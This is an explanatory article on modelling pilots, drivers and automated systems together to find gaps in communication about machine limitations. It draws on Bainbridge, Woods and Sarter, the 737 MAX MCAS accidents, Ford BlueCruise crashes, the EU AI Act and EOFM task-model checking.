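# Modelling people and machines together to find communication gaps before an emergency

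## Operators and machines as a team, and how a message goes missing

Joint modelling of people and machines is a set of methods from human factors research and safety engineering. An analyst describes a person and an automated system in one model, then searches it for situations in which one of them lacks a fact that the other could supply. The person, called the operator, supervises, directs or works with the machine and may have to take over from it. The machine, which engineers often call the automation, ranges from an autopilot that follows fixed rules to a system built on learned AI.

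Every machine has limitations, which are conditions in which it cannot do its part reliably or at all. Many of them lie at the edge of its operating envelope, the range of conditions for which it was designed and tested. Disclosure means informing the operator of a limitation, whether through a manual, a training course, a display, an alert or a message. It can fail because the designers never provided for it, because the operator cannot make sense of it, or because it comes too late to act on. Accident investigators find such failures afterwards, whereas a joint model is meant to find them during design or in use, before anyone is harmed.

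### When a machine counts as a teammate

Many machines raise no such problem because they are only tools. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies study of AI in military operations, takes its definition of a team from research on human crews. A team has two or more members who share goals, have assigned roles and depend on one another. By this definition, a soldier's gun, helmet and map are tools, however heavily the soldier relies on them, because they have no capabilities or understanding that interlock with the soldier's own. Several people who report separately to one officer and receive separate orders are not a team either.

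There is less agreement on how much independence a machine needs to be called a teammate. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) ranks the arrangements from plain interaction, in which a human makes the decisions through an interface, up to human-autonomy teaming, in which agents with distinct roles act independently. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA paper on electric air taxis by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, requires more. It describes a teammate that can scan its surroundings, decide and learn from what happens, with more autonomy than current systems have.

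Searching for missing messages requires only the less demanding definition of a team, in which operator and machine depend on each other's work to reach a shared goal (for the machine, the goal its designers built it to serve). A pilot and a simple autopilot meet this definition. The pilot depends on the autopilot to keep the aircraft level while handling the radio and the weather, and the autopilot depends on the pilot to choose the altitude and to fly when it disconnects.

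Some researchers object to calling people and machines a "team". According to a National Academies committee, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 that designers cannot deliver a perfect teammate and that the image may mislead users. He prefers "supertools", "tele-bots" or "active appliances", names that make clear that the human is in control. The committee agreed that current AI falls well short of a good teammate, but kept the word because more capable machines need more coordination and because the criteria for a good teammate give designers a goal. It also argued that team members need not be equal in ability or authority, and pointed out that military units have long worked with animals.

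Both sides put the human in charge, so they disagree mainly about what the word leads people to expect. Cockpit research partly supports Shneiderman. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, observed that in a well-coordinated human crew, the person at the controls mentions unusual difficulty or growing effort. In an open workspace, a supervisor can also see the effort and ask about it. Automation, however, can compensate for trouble silently until it nears its limits. A pilot who thinks of the autopilot as a colleague may therefore expect it to report difficulty when it wasn't designed to.

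### Why people who only monitor lose track

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mostly about industrial process control, is the classic account of the operator's side. Bainbridge argued that designers who consider the operator unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the same operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong, and automation makes both harder.

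Monitoring is the first thing to fail. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over is harder still. Someone actively controlling a process keeps a current picture of it in their head, made up less of raw readings than of predictions and decisions already worked out. This picture takes time to build, and Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has been monitoring an automated plant and must suddenly act doesn't have that time, so they act on minimal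 information. Manual skill also decays without use, and operators tend to have to take over when the process is already going wrong and needs better than average handling.

Automation takes operators out of active control, and they then perform worse when control comes back. Researchers call this combined effect the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge drew on other people's studies rather than running her own experiment, so the half-hour figure is not a constant that applies to every cockpit. Neogi and colleagues point out that the report usually cited for the claim that humans monitor badly found them to be poor *passive* monitors. This matters for design because the weakness comes partly from human attention and partly from the job designers give operators.

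Bainbridge also observed that an automatic controller can "camouflage" a failure. Because the controller counteracts every drift in the variable it controls, the trend becomes visible only when it is beyond control. She concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

### Automation surprises

An automation surprise occurs when a machine does something its operator did not expect, including nothing at all. Woods and Sarter studied these events through simulator sessions, pilot surveys and incident reports, and found a common pattern. First, a pilot makes an entry that would be right in another mode, for example, or the system changes mode by its own internal logic. The pilot is then mistaken about what the automation is set up to do. The displays usually contain evidence of this, but crews generally notice only when the aircraft misbehaves, for example by flying through the altitude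 at which it should have levelled off, and they can't begin to recover until then.

The risk was greatest when automation acted without an immediately preceding command, operators had gaps in their mental model of how it worked, and it gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next. Norman (1989) emphasised feedback most. He thought the automation of the time was at an awkward intermediate level, powerful enough to take over work that people used to do but too limited to handle every abnormality or to give the continual feedback that human operators routinely give one another. He thought designers should make it either less intelligent or more intelligent.

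Thirty years later, Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, still considered these events a significant safety concern and described a field divided over how to explain them. One school measures the individual's cognition against a norm. The other treats making sense of the situation as spread across people and equipment. A joint model fits the second school better, though it also needs a good account of the individual.

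### An invented example: the autopilot in ice

The following case is invented, and its numbers describe no real aircraft. It is small enough to work through by hand.

Suppose an autopilot is holding altitude while ice builds up on the aircraft. To keep the aircraft level, it has to move the controls further and further from their normal position, within a limited range called its control travel. It uses 40% of that travel at the start and 5 percentage points more each minute, so after *t* minutes it uses 40 + 5*t* per cent. After 12 minutes it reaches 100% and disconnects. The display reads "altitude hold" throughout.

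| Time | Control travel in use | Display | State of the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 40% | "altitude hold" | Level |
| 4 min | 60% | "altitude hold" | Level |
| 8 min | 80% | "altitude hold" | Level |
| 12 min | 100% | "altitude hold" | Autopilot disconnects, unannounced |
| 12 min 20 s | None: autopilot off | "altitude hold" | Pilot loses control |

The pilot needs 2 minutes to notice the trouble, understand it and take over, but has only 20 seconds after an unannounced disconnection. For the first 12 minutes, the altitude, which is the reading the pilot has most reason to check, is exactly what it should be.

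Pilots still receive warnings about the real pattern behind this example. In a briefing published on 16 November 2026, the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, a US safety group, cautioned that ice, fuel imbalances and faulty sensor inputs may go unnoticed while the automation maintains heading or altitude (reported in Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*). An earlier fact sheet, the General Aviation Joint Steering Committee's *CFIT/Automation Overreliance*, describes pilots on autopilot at night who failed to notice ice until the autopilot disconnected because it could no longer maintain altitude.

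Neither document gives a rate for this. Both give an estimate of about 40 accidents a year, half of them fatal, for controlled flight into terrain, in which an aircraft under control hits the ground or an obstacle. By the fact sheet's definition, that category excludes an aircraft that goes out of control after a disconnection. The remedies Walsh lists all fall to the pilot: understanding the system's limitations, knowing how to disconnect it quickly, practising flying by hand and keeping up training. These may well help, but none of them shows the pilot the share of control travel.

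### What counts as a communication gap

That missing number is a communication gap, which occurs when one member of the team needs a fact that the other has or could have, and does not get it in usable form in time. The definition includes facts the other could have because designers may have left out a sensor or a calculation that would have been easy to include. The machine can also lack a fact that the operator has. A pilot may know from the forecast that ice is likely but have no way to enter that into an autopilot whose settings should depend on it.

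A useful test is to ask whether events would have gone differently if the fact had arrived clearly and with time to spare. In the invented case they would have, because a pilot who knew at minute 4 that the autopilot was using 60% of its travel, and that this figure was rising, could have taken over by hand or flown out of the icing.

A component failure occurs when a part does not do what its specification requires. No part of the invented aircraft has failed. The autopilot held altitude for as long as it could and disconnected at its limit, as its makers intended. After real accidents, Woods and Sarter heard designers defend a system in the same way, by saying it had "performed as designed".

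Operator error, in the strict sense, means that the operator had the relevant fact in usable form and in time but still acted wrongly. A recent accident shows how much care it takes to distinguish this from a missing message. *NTSB Cites Airspeed, Weight in Bering Air Accident* (Ryan, 2026) summarises the US accident investigators' final report on a Cessna Caravan that crashed off Nome, Alaska, in February 2025, killing all ten people aboard. The aircraft met severe icing and its airspeed fell to 99 knots, which set off the low-airspeed awareness system and automatically disengaged the autopilot. The pilot then made control inputs that led to a stall. The investigators cited inadequate airspeed management and an aircraft 991 pounds over its weight limit for those conditions. They did not blame a silent autopilot, although the sequence resembles the altitude-hold example.

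Even so, they traced the poor monitoring of airspeed to workload and degraded awareness, causes that the label "operator error" would leave out. Woods and Sarter distrust the label in general. Their standard counterexample is the mode error, which requires both a user who has lost track of the current mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes.

Conflicting goals are a different problem from missing information. Suppose the pilot can see the control travel increasing and is willing to descend into warmer air, but the designers built the autopilot to hold its altitude no matter what. Another message wouldn't help, because the pilot and the autopilot both already have the information. The remedy is to change the autopilot's priorities or the pilot's power to override them.

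### One model instead of two

A joint model represents the operator's behaviour, the machine's behaviour and what passes between them together. Separate models leave out what passes between the two, and the altitude-hold example shows what is missed as a result.

Modelled alone, the autopilot has two states, engaged and disconnected, and it disconnects at 100% of control travel. An engineer checks that it holds altitude while engaged and disconnects at its limit, and the model passes. The pilot's model has three states: monitoring, working out what is wrong, and flying by hand. A cue, such as a changed display or a drifting altitude, moves the pilot out of monitoring, and 2 minutes after the cue the pilot is flying by hand. A psychologist checks that every cue ends with the pilot in control, and this model passes too. But the engineer has assumed that someone will be ready to fly when the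 autopilot disconnects, and the psychologist has assumed that the cue will come early enough.

In one run of the combined pilot and autopilot models, the autopilot changes state at minute 12 without sending a message. The display does not change, so the pilot's model stays in its monitoring state. The first cue is the aircraft's own motion, and 20 seconds later it is too late for the pilot to respond. Analysts call a possible sequence of events like this a trace, and this one does not appear in either model alone.

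Aircraft certification shows how the division arises. The industry's standard hazard analysis method, as Neogi and colleagues describe it, requires analysts to state how they expect the crew to respond to each failure condition, but a separate human factors team does the work to support those statements. Crews do not always react as designers expect. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked the standards committees for aircraft development and for human factors to address the problem, but by 2025 the industry still had no well-established common document on how to validate assumptions about crew responses.

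The same NASA paper describes a joint model that researchers at Pennsylvania State University used to simulate a day of cookie deliveries by drone. The simulation had 5 vehicles, 60 flights and several agents sharing the work, and one vehicle had a degraded battery that would eventually leave it without enough energy to finish a flight. The researchers varied who held which information and when the monitoring took place. Detection accuracy varied significantly with both, and no version detected the fault perfectly. A model of only the battery, or of only one person's attention, could not have produced this result. The simulation does not measure how often real drone crews miss a bad battery.

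Before searching for a gap in this way, the analyst has to decide what counts as telling the pilot. A sentence about icing in the manual and an alarm at minute 12 both tell the pilot in some sense, but neither would have saved the hypothetical flight. The analyst therefore needs a stricter standard, which has five conditions.

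## What makes the disclosure of a limitation adequate

The best way to tell an operator about a limitation depends on the kind of limitation. Manufacturers can describe some limitations in a manual years before a flight, but others arise in flight, when only the machine's own sensors can detect them.

### Four kinds of limitation

A fixed design limit is something the machine never does because of its design. The autopilot in the altitude-hold example, for instance, can never use more than 100% of its control travel. At the edge of the operating envelope, every part of the machine works, but conditions are close to the worst its makers tested. A degraded state is a current loss of ability, for example because a sensor has failed. The last kind of limitation is the machine's uncertainty about its output, which can change from one output to the next.

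| Kind of limitation | Version in the icing example | What can detect it | Natural place to disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed design limit | Control travel ends at 100% | The makers, before delivery | Manual and training |
| Edge of the operating envelope | Ice builds up faster than in any test flight | Sensors that measure conditions | Display or alert |
| Degraded state | An ice detector has failed | A self-test, or comparison with a second detector | Status message |
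| Uncertainty about output | Two airspeed sensors differ, so the autopilot's correction may be wrong | Software that compares its inputs | A figure or flag beside the output |

One flight can involve several of these. In the original example, heavy ice pushes the autopilot towards a fixed design limit. A manual entry about that limit is the same for every flight, so the pilot cannot learn from it that the autopilot is 4 minutes from the limit on this one.

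Researchers classify failures more often than limitations. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (Hora de Carvalho, 2024) summarises a scheme by Skraaning and colleagues that sorts automation failures by cause: single components, interactions between components, designs that do not fit human abilities, and mistakes by people or organisations. This scheme helps an investigator after an accident. An analyst looking for missing messages has to start earlier, because a fixed design limit exists from delivery, whether or not anything fails.

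### How disclosure differs from explanation, transparency and alarms

If the autopilot's display at minute 8 read "80% of control travel, rising", that would be disclosure, because it would tell the pilot that a limit was approaching. An explanation gives the reasons for an output, such as that the tail controls have moved because ice has disturbed the airflow. The pilot could act on the disclosure without the explanation.

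Transparency in the general sense means access to information about how a machine works, such as its source code or test results. A pilot could have all of that and still not know the current control travel. A failure alarm, such as a horn at minute 12, is disclosure in the broad sense, but it sounds only after the machine has reached its limit and a function has stopped.

A US aviation law rule on cockpit alerts comes close to a standard of adequacy. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, alerts must give the crew the information to identify an abnormal condition and determine what to do, if anything. Crews must also be able to detect and understand the alerts easily in all foreseeable conditions, including when several appear at once. But the rule governs alerts about abnormal conditions. An autopilot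 using 60% of its control travel is arguably working normally, so its makers could comply without displaying anything.

### Five conditions

A broader standard has to cover manuals and training as well as alerts, and trouble that is still on its way. The following is a working definition, put together from accident reports and human factors research for the analyses that follow. No regulator has adopted it as a whole. The disclosure of a limitation is adequate if it meets all five conditions:

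1. Detection: the machine or its makers can detect the limitation.
2. Duty: someone has the duty to pass it on, and the operator's work calls for it.
3. Path: a path carries it to the operator.
4. Clarity: what the operator sees or hears is enough to tell apart states that need different actions.
5. Timing: it arrives early enough for the operator to act.

The makers' knowledge counts as detection because they don't need a sensor to find a limit they designed. The duty condition also excludes trivia, since the pilot has no use for most of what the autopilot's software computes. A path can be a display, a sound, a training session or a note from the last crew, but a document in the maker's files doesn't count. Clarity depends on the actions available, so two internal states can share one display if the operator should do the same thing in both. To judge timing, the analyst compares the time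 budget with the time operators actually take.

The altitude-hold autopilot meets only the first condition. It must register its control travel to disconnect at 100%, so the information exists. But its designers made nobody responsible for passing the information on and built no path for it. The display reads "altitude hold" at both 40% and 100%, although a pilot should act differently at each. The first cue comes 20 seconds before loss of control, and the pilot needs 2 minutes. Adding a horn at minute 12 would create a path but give the pilot no more time.

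### "Strong, silent" automation

Woods and Sarter call such machines "strong, silent" automation. They are strong because they can act for a long time without a new command, and silent because they give little feedback. Like the controllers Bainbridge described, they can hide a growing disturbance by compensating for it until they can compensate no further. The operator then suddenly has to fly an aircraft that is already in difficulty.

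The machine could indicate how hard it is working, as a human co-pilot would, but a single warning threshold is difficult to choose. If the autopilot in the example warned at 50% of control travel, the warning might sound on many uneventful flights. A warning at 95%, which the autopilot reaches at minute 11, would leave the pilot only 1 minute 20 seconds. A continuous display of control travel removes the need to choose a threshold, but it helps only if the pilot looks at it.

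### What Boeing 737 MAX pilots did not know

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that Boeing added to the 737 MAX, is a real case with a detailed official record. The aircraft's larger engines changed its handling when the nose was high, and Boeing wanted it to handle enough like the previous 737 that pilots would need no simulator training. When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps up, and it relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

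On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. According to the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019), a repair shop had most likely miscalibrated the left sensor, which read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS therefore pushed the nose down repeatedly. Whenever a pilot countered it with the electric trim switches, the software reset and could act again 5 seconds later. Each activation could move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees, and two without correction were enough to reach its nose-down limit.

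The detection condition held because the readings from the aircraft's two sensors differed by those 21 degrees, and the flight recorder stored both. Boeing also knew that MCAS relied on a single sensor, which was a fixed design limit.

However, nobody had the duty to tell pilots. In March 2016 Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the crew manual and the list of differences from the older model, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, accepted. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked without pilot input, that crews would not expect to encounter it in normal operation, and that existing procedures covered any malfunction. The rule on manuals supported this view because it excludes information that is not directly related to airworthiness or not under the crew's control. KNKT found that the discussions had not covered the kind of failure that later occurred.

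An alert reading "AOA DISAGREE" should have warned the pilots of the sensor fault. *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2019), which relied on public information, described the alert as an option that airlines could buy. KNKT had better evidence and found that Boeing had intended the alert to work, as it did on earlier 737s, but had not enabled it correctly. Neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed the error before the aircraft entered service.

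A second communication path, between people, also failed. On the previous flight of the same aircraft, another crew had met the same fault and stopped it by using the cutout switches to turn off the stabiliser's electric motor. Their captain logged three instrument problems afterwards but left out the continuous stall warning and the use of the switches. The mechanics and the next crew therefore could not learn from the log that turning off the motor had stopped the fault.

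The cues the pilots did receive were unclear. The false reading set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, as well as the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. None of these indicated a problem with the stabiliser. Pilots have a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, but a typical runaway is continuous, whereas MCAS moved the stabiliser, stopped and started again. A crew unaware of MCAS could also mistake its movements for those of the ordinary speed-trim system. KNKT added that the noise of the stick shaker could have masked the sound of the trim wheel turning.

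Boeing followed FAA guidance and assumed that crews would respond correctly within 3 seconds. The previous crew took 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations to arrive at the cutout switches, even though a third pilot in the cockpit pointed out that the aircraft was diving. These two times measure different things, and one crew's time is not an average. Both crews pulled back on the column within about 3 seconds of the first activation, but working out the cause took longer, and the accident crew never managed it.

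Boeing's simulator tests were unlikely to reveal the difference. The NTSB found that Boeing had made the simulated stabiliser move directly, without simulating the false sensor reading that would trigger the movement, so the test pilots did not experience the stick shaker and the other alerts. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would readily recognise such a movement, trim out the resulting forces at once and follow their memorised procedures. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, said that the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed".

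The second accident shows the limits of a late disclosure. In November 2018 the FAA ordered a revision to the manual that described the effects of a false reading and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. Four months later an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people aboard. Its crew had discussed the switches, and the recorder data suggest they used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The data also suggest the switches were back on about 32 seconds before impact, and another automatic nose-down command followed.

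Knowing the remedy did not save that flight, so the limitation itself needed fixing too. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading and never commands more than a pilot can override with the column. Boeing also updated the manuals and training.

### A car that does not slow for stopped vehicles

Drivers receive far less training than pilots, and often have only a manual and a dashboard to learn from. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 involving Ford Mustang Mach-Es. Both were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. In San Antonio, one of the Fords hit a stationary car at about 75 mph and killed that car's driver. In Philadelphia, the other hit a stationary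 car at about 72 mph and pushed it into a second stationary car, and the drivers of both stationary cars died.

By design, the adaptive cruise control in the Ford cars does not slow down above 65 mph for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this limit because the sensors can mistake signs and overpasses for stopped vehicles, and sudden needless braking endangers other traffic. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but it does not mention this limit.

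Automatic emergency braking is a separate system, and the manual's description of it was hard to interpret. According to the manual, the system can detect stationary vehicles and works up to the car's top speed, though less well in some conditions, including at night. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to react to a stationary vehicle at highway speed at night. The NTSB called the information in the manual "somewhat conflicting".

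Ford had chosen the cruise-control limit, so detecting it was no obstacle. Drivers needed to know about the limit because they were responsible for spotting stopped vehicles, but the manual did not mention it. The dashboard icons that the NTSB describes distinguish hands-free from hands-required driving, so a driver could not learn from them alone that the car treats stopped vehicles differently at 64 and 66 mph. In Philadelphia, the car's software requested a collision warning at most 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 21 feet away. Investigators could not establish whether the warning reached the driver.

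The San Antonio driver did get two alerts for looking away from the road, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Neither gave him any information about the stopped car or the cruise control. The car's camera system also failed to detect that he was distracted in the last 5 seconds, when he looked ahead for at most 0.4 seconds. It classed him as attentive because it counted a driver as distracted only after more than 5 continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer.

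A better manual might not have prevented either crash. The NTSB attributed both mainly to distraction and overreliance on the automation, and the Philadelphia crash also to alcohol. The San Antonio driver was looking at the navigation screen, and the NTSB found evidence that he understood the system's limitations. If a cause is judged by whether supplying the missing information would have changed events, the manual's omission is a weak candidate. The lack of a clear warning several seconds before impact is a stronger one, but the car's sensors may not have been able to support such a warning.

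Ford allowed drivers to set the cruise speed well above the speed limit, which left them to judge the risk given the limits of emergency braking at night. The investigators wrote that expecting drivers to do this "is not an effective safety strategy". They recommended that Ford limit speeding in BlueCruise and stop drivers from turning off emergency braking while using the system.

### Can a machine detect its own limits?

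Detection was the easy condition to meet in these cases, because a designer had chosen the limit or a second sensor contradicted the first. But even simple machines can fail it. Software with a single sensor may be unable to recognise a plausible but false reading. If two sensors disagree, the software can tell that one is wrong but not which, and a third sensor allows a majority vote.

*Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2020) says the software should receive one of three results: angle too high, angle not too high, or sensors out of order. A machine needs the third result to disclose that it cannot determine whether the angle is too high. The paper also points out that designers who use both sensors must still decide which error is worse. The software should act when either sensor indicates danger if missing a real stall is worse,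 but wait for both if a needless intervention is worse.

Limitations are harder to detect in AI that learns from examples, because no engineer has written down where it stops being reliable. Makers can test it and publish an average error rate, but an operator cannot tell from an average whether the answer on the screen is wrong. For that, the system needs a usable estimate of its own uncertainty for each answer.

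A confidence estimate is useful if it is well calibrated, so that about 80% of the outputs given with 80% confidence are correct, for example. But confidence can be badly wrong. In San Antonio, the Ford's camera system classed the driver as attentive with medium to high confidence. In Philadelphia, the car's combined radar and camera system detected a stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact but did not brake, because it had low confidence that the car was a threat. Earlier notice of that low confidence might have helped a driver, but the software used it only to decide against braking.

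Language models can disclose uncertainty by declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often they do so on factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the percentage of questions on which a model guessed instead of declining, out of those it did not answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

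To see what these rates mean for a user, suppose each model answered 70 of 100 questions correctly. That figure is invented, and the models' real accuracy differs.

| Model | Guessing rate | Wrong answers | Questions declined | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 18 | 12 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 15 | 15 | 18% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 3 | 27 | 5% |
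| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 1 | 29 | 2% |

If the models had equal knowledge, a user of the first would get a wrong answer one time in five, and a user of the last about one time in sixty. The spread suggests that frequent guessing is avoidable in today's models, though the test does not show what produces the difference. A low rate does not prove good self-knowledge, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. The test also covers only factual recall, so a model that declines obscure questions may still fail to flag that a long task with many steps is beyond its ability.

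### Objections to telling operators more

Operators in trouble often have too many messages already. Citing earlier research, the NTSB noted that competing alerts can exceed a pilot's mental resources, narrow attention and delay the response. It gave the example of Air France flight 447, which was lost over the Atlantic in 2009. The crew received a succession of failure messages, but these did not help them identify the cause, which was blocked airspeed probes. Bergstra and Burgess reconstructed a similar argument for the 737 MAX, that an alert about disagreeing sensors would be useless to pilots who did not know MCAS existed and would only add to their mental load.

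That argument is sound within limits, but it supports telling pilots about MCAS at least as well as it supports withholding the alert. The duty and clarity conditions already rule out messages that the operator cannot use. To improve diagnosis, the NTSB recommended cockpit systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action when several alerts appear together, which could leave the crew with less to sort through.

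False alarms are harder to solve because dangerous events are rare. Suppose only 1 in 10,000 stationary objects detected by a car's radar is a stopped vehicle in its lane, and the software catches 99% of these but wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It would give about 100 false warnings for every correct one, and drivers would soon ignore them. Designers can require less evidence for a warning than for emergency braking, as Ford did, but they still have to trade missed hazards against false alarms. This trade-off applies only to live warnings; a sentence in the manual about the 65 mph limit would have caused no false alarms.

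Disclosing a limitation in the manual could mainly protect the manufacturer, who can then point to it and blame the operator. No definition of adequacy can settle who is liable, but under the five conditions a page in a manual is not enough when the operator needs a live warning. There is also reason to account for the operator more carefully in the design, because a safety case that depends on the pilot's response also depends on what the pilot knows. KNKT noted that aircraft safety assessments leave human error out of the probability calculation, even though designers often rely on the crew to contain a failure.

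Nobody can disclose a limit that nobody knows about, and such a limit is not a communication gap, because neither side has the information. Makers can still disclose which conditions they tested, so that operators know when they are outside them. Makers may also have had the means to discover the limit. KNKT reported that in the 17 years before the Lion Air crash, 737s had 25 stick-shaker activations during or shortly after take-off, mostly because of faulty angle-of-attack sensors. That is rare over more than 240 million flight hours, but KNKT concluded that Boeing should have foreseen and assessed such a failure.

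### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes part of this a legal obligation for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to supply instructions covering the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. The instructions go to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which may not be the person at the screen.

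Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

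Together the two articles cover much of the duty, path and clarity conditions. They are weaker on timing, since neither sets a minimum interval between a warning and the moment a person must act. They would also have had little direct effect on the cases above. Article 2 leaves aircraft and cars largely to separate EU safety laws, and MCAS, which followed fixed rules, probably would not count as AI under the Act.

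These duties also do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring or critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

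Article 14 also requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. To judge whether they do, a provider needs a description of the operator's work as well as knowledge of the machine. The same limitation may be irrelevant to someone checking results at leisure but urgent for someone about to act on them.

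## Tasks: generating the ways human and machine work can combine

Human factors engineers describe an operator's work through task analysis. In the most familiar form, hierarchical task analysis, an analyst divides a goal into subgoals and keeps dividing until each step is something a person can do directly. A plan at each level gives the order of the steps and what triggers each one. In the altitude-hold example, the pilot's goal of a safe flight might divide into navigating, talking to air traffic control and supervising the autopilot. Supervising might then divide into reading the altitude, looking for ice and taking over.

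The product is usually a chart for people to read. *Cognitive Analyses for Interface Design Using Dual N-Back Tasks*, a study of mental workload, is typical. The researchers divided a laboratory session into five subtasks and twelve smaller ones, and expected most errors in the part that demanded the most memory and calculation. They then drew nine diagrams of the states that participant and equipment could pass through together, and used them before the session to prevent possible errors.

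A chart works for a dozen steps in a fixed order. It is much less useful when activities overlap or repeat while the machine changes state, because nobody will check all the possible orders by hand. The analyst then needs a task model precise enough for a computer to run.

### Writing the operator's work as a task model

The Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM) is a language for writing task models. *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models* (Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass, 2011) defines the language's rules exactly and presents a program that translates EOFM models so they can be checked automatically.

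An EOFM model is a tree. At the top are activities, each directed at a goal, which divide into smaller activities and finally into actions. An action is a single thing the operator does, such as pressing a button, or a single mental step, such as remembering a heading. Each activity can have three conditions:

- The precondition must hold before the activity can start.
- The repeat condition must hold before it can run again.
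- The completion condition describes what is true once it has finished.

The pilot's activity "take over" might have the precondition that the pilot has noticed a cue and the completion condition that the pilot is flying by hand. "Scan the instruments" would need a repeat condition, such as that the autopilot is still on.

Each activity has an operator, in the mathematical sense, that controls how the items below it combine. There are ten operators, including the one for communication between people.

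| Operator | How many items the person must do | Order |
|---|---|---|
| optor_seq, optor_par | None, some or all | Any; one at a time (seq) or overlapping (par) |
| or_seq, or_par | At least one | Any; one at a time or overlapping |
| and_seq, and_par | All | Any; one at a time or overlapping |
| xor | Exactly one | Not applicable |
| ord | All | As listed |
| sync | All | Simultaneous |
| com | All | Simultaneous, with information passing between people |

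The choice of operator determines how many sequences of actions the model contains. For three actions, there is one sequence under ord, six under and_seq and 26 under optor_par. The 26 include the case in which the person does none of the actions.

Bolton and Bass (2017), in *Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM)*, describe a hazard found this way. Before landing, pilots arm the spoilers, plates on the wings that slow the aircraft and reduce its lift. Arming them is one item on a checklist that pilots generally follow in order but can complete out of order. With and_par in place of ord, the model included cases where the pilot armed the spoilers before opening the landing-gear doors. On a real aircraft, that could deploy the spoilers too early and cause a hard landing.

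Writing the model can itself expose a gap, because the modeller has to settle details that a reader can overlook. Researchers who turned the alarm instructions for a heart pump into EOFM found that the patient manual did not specify which end of a battery cable to disconnect.

### Translating, joining and searching

The next step is to translate the task model into the input language of a model checker, a program that automatically searches every state a formal model can reach. Every activity and action becomes a variable with one of three values: Ready, Executing or Done. The operators become logical conditions on these variables. Where items must run one at a time, for example, an item can start only if

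*parent = Executing, and no sibling = Executing*

An activity's parent is the activity directly above it, and its siblings are the other items under the same parent. Under ord, the second half changes to "previous sibling = Done", and under xor to "every sibling = Ready". An activity can end when none of its items is Executing and enough of them are Done to satisfy its operator. These rules and the analyst's three conditions together determine every change an activity can make.

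| Change | When it can happen |
|---|---|
| Ready to Executing | It can start, its precondition holds and its completion condition does not |
| Ready to Done | It can start, but its completion condition already holds |
| Executing to Executing | It can end, its repeat condition holds and its completion condition does not; everything below it returns to Ready |
| Executing to Done | It can end and its completion condition holds |
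| Done to Ready | The activity above it resets or repeats |

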